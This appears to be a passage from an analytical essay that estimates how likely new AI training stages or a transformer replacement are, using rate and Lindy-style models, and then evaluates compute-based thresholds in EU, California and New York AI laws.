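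If a method already works, the best guide to the probability of a change is how fast its use is growing. For example, a forecaster can track the share of pull requests that agents open on GitHub. If nobody has shown that the method works, the forecaster has little to go on except how often similar methods have appeared before.

### Estimating from a constant rate

Suppose new training stages arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Divide a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of an arrival in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of no arrival in the whole period is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt). The chance of at least one arrival is therefore

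1 − exp(−λt)

In the seven years from 2020 to 2026, developers added two training stages after pre-training, if supervised fine-tuning and RLHF count as one and RLVR as the other. So the rate λ is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29 new stages a year, and the chance of a new stage is 13% within six months and 25% within a year.

The count of two is a judgement. RLHF might fail Karpathy's test because it used so little computation at first. Raschka's list of yearly focuses, on the other hand, has four entries.

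| What the forecaster counts | New stages, 2020 to 2026 | Within six months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 1 | 7% | 13% |
| RLHF and RLVR | 2 | 13% | 25% |
| Raschka's four, plus on-policy distillation | 5 | 30% | 51% |

The estimate also depends on the starting year. A count that begins in January 2022 has two stages in five years, which gives a probability of 18% for six months. A count that begins a year later has one stage in four years, which gives 12%.

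Two events are very weak evidence for a rate, even if everyone agrees on what to count. If the true rate were 0.076 stages a year, the chance of seeing two or more in seven years would be 10%, and if it were 0.76, the chance of seeing two or fewer would also be 10%. Any rate between these is reasonably compatible with the record, and the chance of a new stage within six months ranges from 4% to 32% across them. The 13% is a sensible starting point, but a forecaster should readily abandon it when better evidence appears.

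Two events also can't show that the rate is constant. Even a pattern with a longer history than two training stages can break. A contributor to the online discussion *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI* had expected AI methods to come in waves, each lasting about ten years until somebody worked out why the method succeeded and the excitement moved elsewhere. The contributor thinks this was "basically correct up until transformers came along around 2017".

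### Estimating from age

There are even fewer past changes of architecture to count, since the transformer has had no successor. Another approach estimates the probability of a change only from how long a method has lasted.

The blogger Scott Alexander applies this rule, which he calls Lindy's Law, to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He is responding to people who say that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects something equally revolutionary in about nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance that it comes within five.

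The rule follows from one assumption, which is that the present is a random moment in the method's lifetime. If so, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Call the fraction f and the method's age a. Its whole life is then a/f. The method ends within the next t years if a/f is less than a + t, which means that f must be greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

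1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Alexander's three years give 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. In December 2026 the transformer is 9.5 years old, so the chance that something displaces it within six months is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%. The chance within a year is 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 10%.

The age rule is roughly the constant-rate method applied to a single event. If a forecaster has seen one arrival in *a* years and had no idea beforehand of even the rate's order of magnitude, averaging 1 − exp(−λt) over all the rates that remain plausible gives exactly t/(a + t).

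Alexander answers two objections. One is that researchers may have found the easy paradigms first, so the next would take longer to find. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances about constant, and that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any field before. He therefore treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait. The other objection is that a new paradigm would take years to become useful, as it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time went into scaling up, and that developers already have the computing power.

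The assumption about a random moment is harder to defend, because people ask how long a method will last when it is new or when a rival appears. The rule gives silly answers for very young methods, such as an 86% chance that a one-month-old training method will be displaced within six months. It also leaves out everything a forecaster knows about a method except its age. In November 2025, it would have given an 11% chance that something would replace the transformer by the end of 2026, while forecasters on Metaculus said 2%. The forecasters appear to have been right, but they will beat the rule by only about 0.15 bits, so this one question is weak evidence that their estimate was better.

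Alexander also makes an argument that counts against using the rule over a few months. He argues that developers won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If scaling stalled, he would expect a few months of confusion while they tried the ideas they already had. The risk of replacement should therefore be below average while scaling works and well above average after a stall. Pre-training loss fell quickly in 2026 at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the 5% for the next six months is probably too high, and about 2% seems more reasonable for a full replacement. A further move towards hybrids is far more likely.

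### Adjusting for faster research and for pauses

Both estimates come from years in which people did nearly all the research. If research now runs twice as fast, λ doubles to 4 ÷ 7, and the chance of a new training stage becomes 25% within six months and 44% within a year. The equivalent step for the age rule is to double t, which raises the chance that something displaces the transformer within six months from 5% to about 10%.

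Doubling is at the high end of what the evidence supports. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers one company and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, which corresponds to a 17–35% chance of a new stage within six months. The estimate also measures how quickly models improve, and they can improve quickly without a new stage if developers use existing stages better, as happened with pre-training in 2026.

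Pauses are easier to handle, because they remove time from the period. If every leading developer stopped for six weeks, about 20 of the 26 weeks would remain, and at the doubled rate the probability would fall from 25% to 20%. A pause at one company would lower it less. Anthropic's delay applies to pre-training its next frontier model, so its researchers can still try new methods on smaller models, and its rivals can carry on.

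A pause across the industry would matter more, but companies can't simply agree on one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a coordinated three-month pause in the next six months. At the doubled rate, a new stage has a 25% chance without the pause and a 13% chance with it. The weighted average is 24%, so a pause this unlikely lowers the forecast by only about one percentage point, even though it would roughly halve the chance of a new stage if it happened.

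### Adjusting for who is speaking

Suppose somebody at a leading company now says that a new training stage will arrive within six months. They may know something, but they may also have shares in the company. Both possibilities fit into one formula:

new odds = old odds × (chance they would say it if it were true ÷ chance they would say it if it were false)

A probability of 13% is odds of about 0.15 to 1. The percentages below are invented, but they show what matters.

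| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a breakthrough in nearly every interview | 80% | 75% | 14% |
| Fairly careful, but has something to sell | 80% | 40% | 24% |
| Names the method and the month | 50% | 5% | 61% |

The third column shows how commercial interest weakens a claim as evidence. An executive who would make the claim whether or not it was true provides almost no evidence, even if they know exactly what their researchers are doing. The first speaker's claim still raises the estimate slightly, because discounting a claim doesn't mean believing the opposite.

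Insiders have done best on matters that their own company controls. Amodei's forecast about code was nearly right for all the useful code written at Anthropic but far too early for the industry, whose habits he had no special way of knowing. Statements against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight. When Sasha Rush bet against the transformer and added that he expected to lose, the remark was better evidence of the transformer's prospects than the bet. Statements in a share prospectus deserve more weight than those in an interview, because investors can sue over them.

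A forecaster should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the speaker expects a new stage because AI has sped up research, and the forecaster has already doubled λ for that reason, the speaker's claim adds very little new evidence.

### A worked forecast

The question is: by 30 June 2027, will three leading developers report a new training stage? As it stands nobody could grade it, so it needs resolution criteria. These are written as of 8 December 2026:

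- *Leading developers* are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.
- A developer *reports* a stage if an official document, published between 8 December 2026 and 30 June 2027, says that a model it has released went through that stage. Leaks and research prototypes don't count.
- A *training stage* is a separate step that changes the model's weights and has its own objective or its own source of feedback. The developer must also credit it with a clear improvement or say that it used at least 5% of the training computation.
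- A stage is *new* if none of the ten had reported it before 8 December 2026. Pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, RLVR, on-policy distillation and variants of these are not new.
- All three developers must report the same kind of stage. If their names for it differ, three judges with no stake in the answer decide by majority.

The list of developers includes several that publish detailed recipes. If it included only the American companies that keep their recipes secret, the answer could be no even if the change had happened.

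If new stages arrive at a rate of two every seven years, the chance of one arriving in the 6.7 months between the two dates is 15%. Raising the rate by half increases the chance to 21%. Doubling the rate would give too much weight to one company's results, and the seven-year average already includes some of the faster research of 2026.

But the question asks for three developers, and the criteria exclude anything that even one has already reported. Both the first report and the copying must therefore fit into 6.7 months. With RLVR, about four months passed between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and January 2025, when DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published reports on models trained this way (R1 and Kimi k1.5). On-policy distillation took up to eight months to spread from *GLM-5* to several rivals' reports. Copying may be quicker now, and some developers may already be working on the same idea without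 saying so. If copying takes four months again, the first report has to appear within the next 2.7 months, which has a 9% chance. Allowing two weeks for pauses lowers that to 8%.

| Step | Assumption | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | two stages in seven years | 15% |
| Faster research | rate 1.5 times as high | 21% |
| Copying | four months from first report to third | 9% |
| Pauses | two weeks lost | 8% |

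The probability would be 2% with the old rate and six months for copying, and 16% with a doubled rate and three months for copying. So the estimate is 8%, with a range of 2–16%. Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores, but there is no comparable record for training methods that would justify raising the estimate.

The wording of the question affects the probability more than any of these adjustments. If one developer were enough, the probability would be about 21%. If on-policy distillation counted as new and earlier reports were allowed, Zhipu, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Meta would already have made the answer yes. Two people who agree about AI could therefore put the chance of "a new training stage by June" at 8% and 99% because they define it differently.

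Some evidence should move the 8% quickly:

- If one of the ten reports a new stage by the end of January, the estimate should rise to perhaps a third. Rivals would have five months to follow, but they don't copy everything.
- A paper from a small team with a large, reproducible gain should raise it a little, since few people noticed GRPO before R1.
- If nobody on the list has reported anything by the end of February, the estimate should fall to about 2%, because only four months would remain for all three reports.
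- A coordinated pause in training would also bring it close to zero.

### Laws that count training computation

A company can revise its plans when methods change, but a law usually stays in place for years. Several AI laws regulate models based on how much computation was used to train them. The chance of at least one new training stage within five years is 76% at the starting rate and 94% at the doubled rate, so the methods behind a definition meant to last that long will probably change.

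Regulators in the European Union presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gives that threshold in the text as of 27 July 2026. The EU had just amended the AI Act, but the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include none to Article 51. Enforcement began on 2 August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

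California and New York use a threshold ten times as high.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| What counts | all computation used for training | the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | the same as California |
| Other tests | the Commission can designate a model below the threshold | extra duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | the same as California |
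| Review | when necessary | every year, first due by 1 January 2027 | every year from 2028 |

The details of California's law come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, and those of New York's law come from the amended bill on the New York State Senate site. The legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date New York's law takes effect. New York at first also used computation to decide which developers were "large", but it now uses revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

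#### The case for keeping them

The strongest practical argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends them as an indirect measure of risk that is objective and allows early intervention. Regulators can require an audit before a run of a certain size, when there is no model yet to test for capabilities.

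The thresholds also don't affect most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so only once or twice a year.

California's law lists what officials must consider when they review the definition. They should prefer one that lets developers know early whether the law covers them, is simple to apply and can be verified by outsiders. A definition based on computation does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third than its supporters suggest, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

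#### The case for changing them

The critics disagree about whether thresholds should go up or down. Some think the European one is too low. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

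Others worry that capable models will fall below the compute threshold, because developers need less computation for the same result as algorithms improve. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

The two complaints assume different purposes for the threshold. It has to rise as training runs grow if it should pick out the few most advanced models, but fall as algorithms improve if it should catch every model above a certain level of danger. Under a recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should be adjusted for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but these developments could support either raising or lowering it.

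Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, those models aren't "frontier models" under California or New York law, although some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model. Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ would also exclude these models from the presumption there.

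The thresholds also don't count computation done after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability which needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. It surveys existing thresholds and finds none that applies to inference. It also lists ways to build a strong model while staying below the thresholds, such as reusing parts of existing models.

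The definitions in California and New York would probably cover a new training stage, because they include any "material modifications". Neither definition mentions the computation that a larger teacher model uses to write training data or guide a student model, though this process, called distillation, is now a normal part of training. A developer could therefore use a lot of computation on the teacher and release a student that stays below the threshold.

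#### What could replace them

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding inference to the measure, as a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = w₁ × log(training computation) + w₂ × log(inference computation)

If w₁ is twice w₂, a model with a tenth of the training computation gets the same score when it uses a hundred times as much computation to answer. But the amount of inference depends on how the model is used. DeepSeek-V4 has three reasoning settings and would have three scores, and a customer could raise the score further by running the model for longer. Regulators would have to choose a standard amount of inference, and the developer might not know the model's score before training.

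Some proposals for international agreements add a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, one of which, by Scher, sets strict limits of 10²⁴ operations in total and 10²³ for post-training. A post-training limit would have made little difference in 2022, when post-training was tiny, but would matter much more now. It would need revising again if developers merged the training stages. The four proposals that set a strict total differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so people could agree on what to measure and still disagree about how high the limit should be.

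Another option is to look at a model's effects. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal by researchers working for the EU to count a model's reach. Reach doesn't depend on the training method, but counting it would probably bring more companies under the rules, and nobody knows a model's reach until people are using it.

It is probably best to keep computation as a first filter and add a way to designate models that fall below it. The EU already has one, with criteria (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) that include a model's number of parameters, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. California and New York would need to change their definition of a frontier model to do the same. An annual review also suits the pace of change better than the EU's "when necessary". At the estimated rates, there is a 25–44%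 chance of a new training stage between annual reviews.

Regulators may soon ask developers for forecasts as well. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal, discussed with the companies that signed the EU's code of practice, under which those companies would estimate when their future models may pass a given level of systemic risk. Developers know their own plans best, but they also have a stake in the answer. If regulators ask for a probability and a deadline each time, they can find out within a few years whose estimates to trust.
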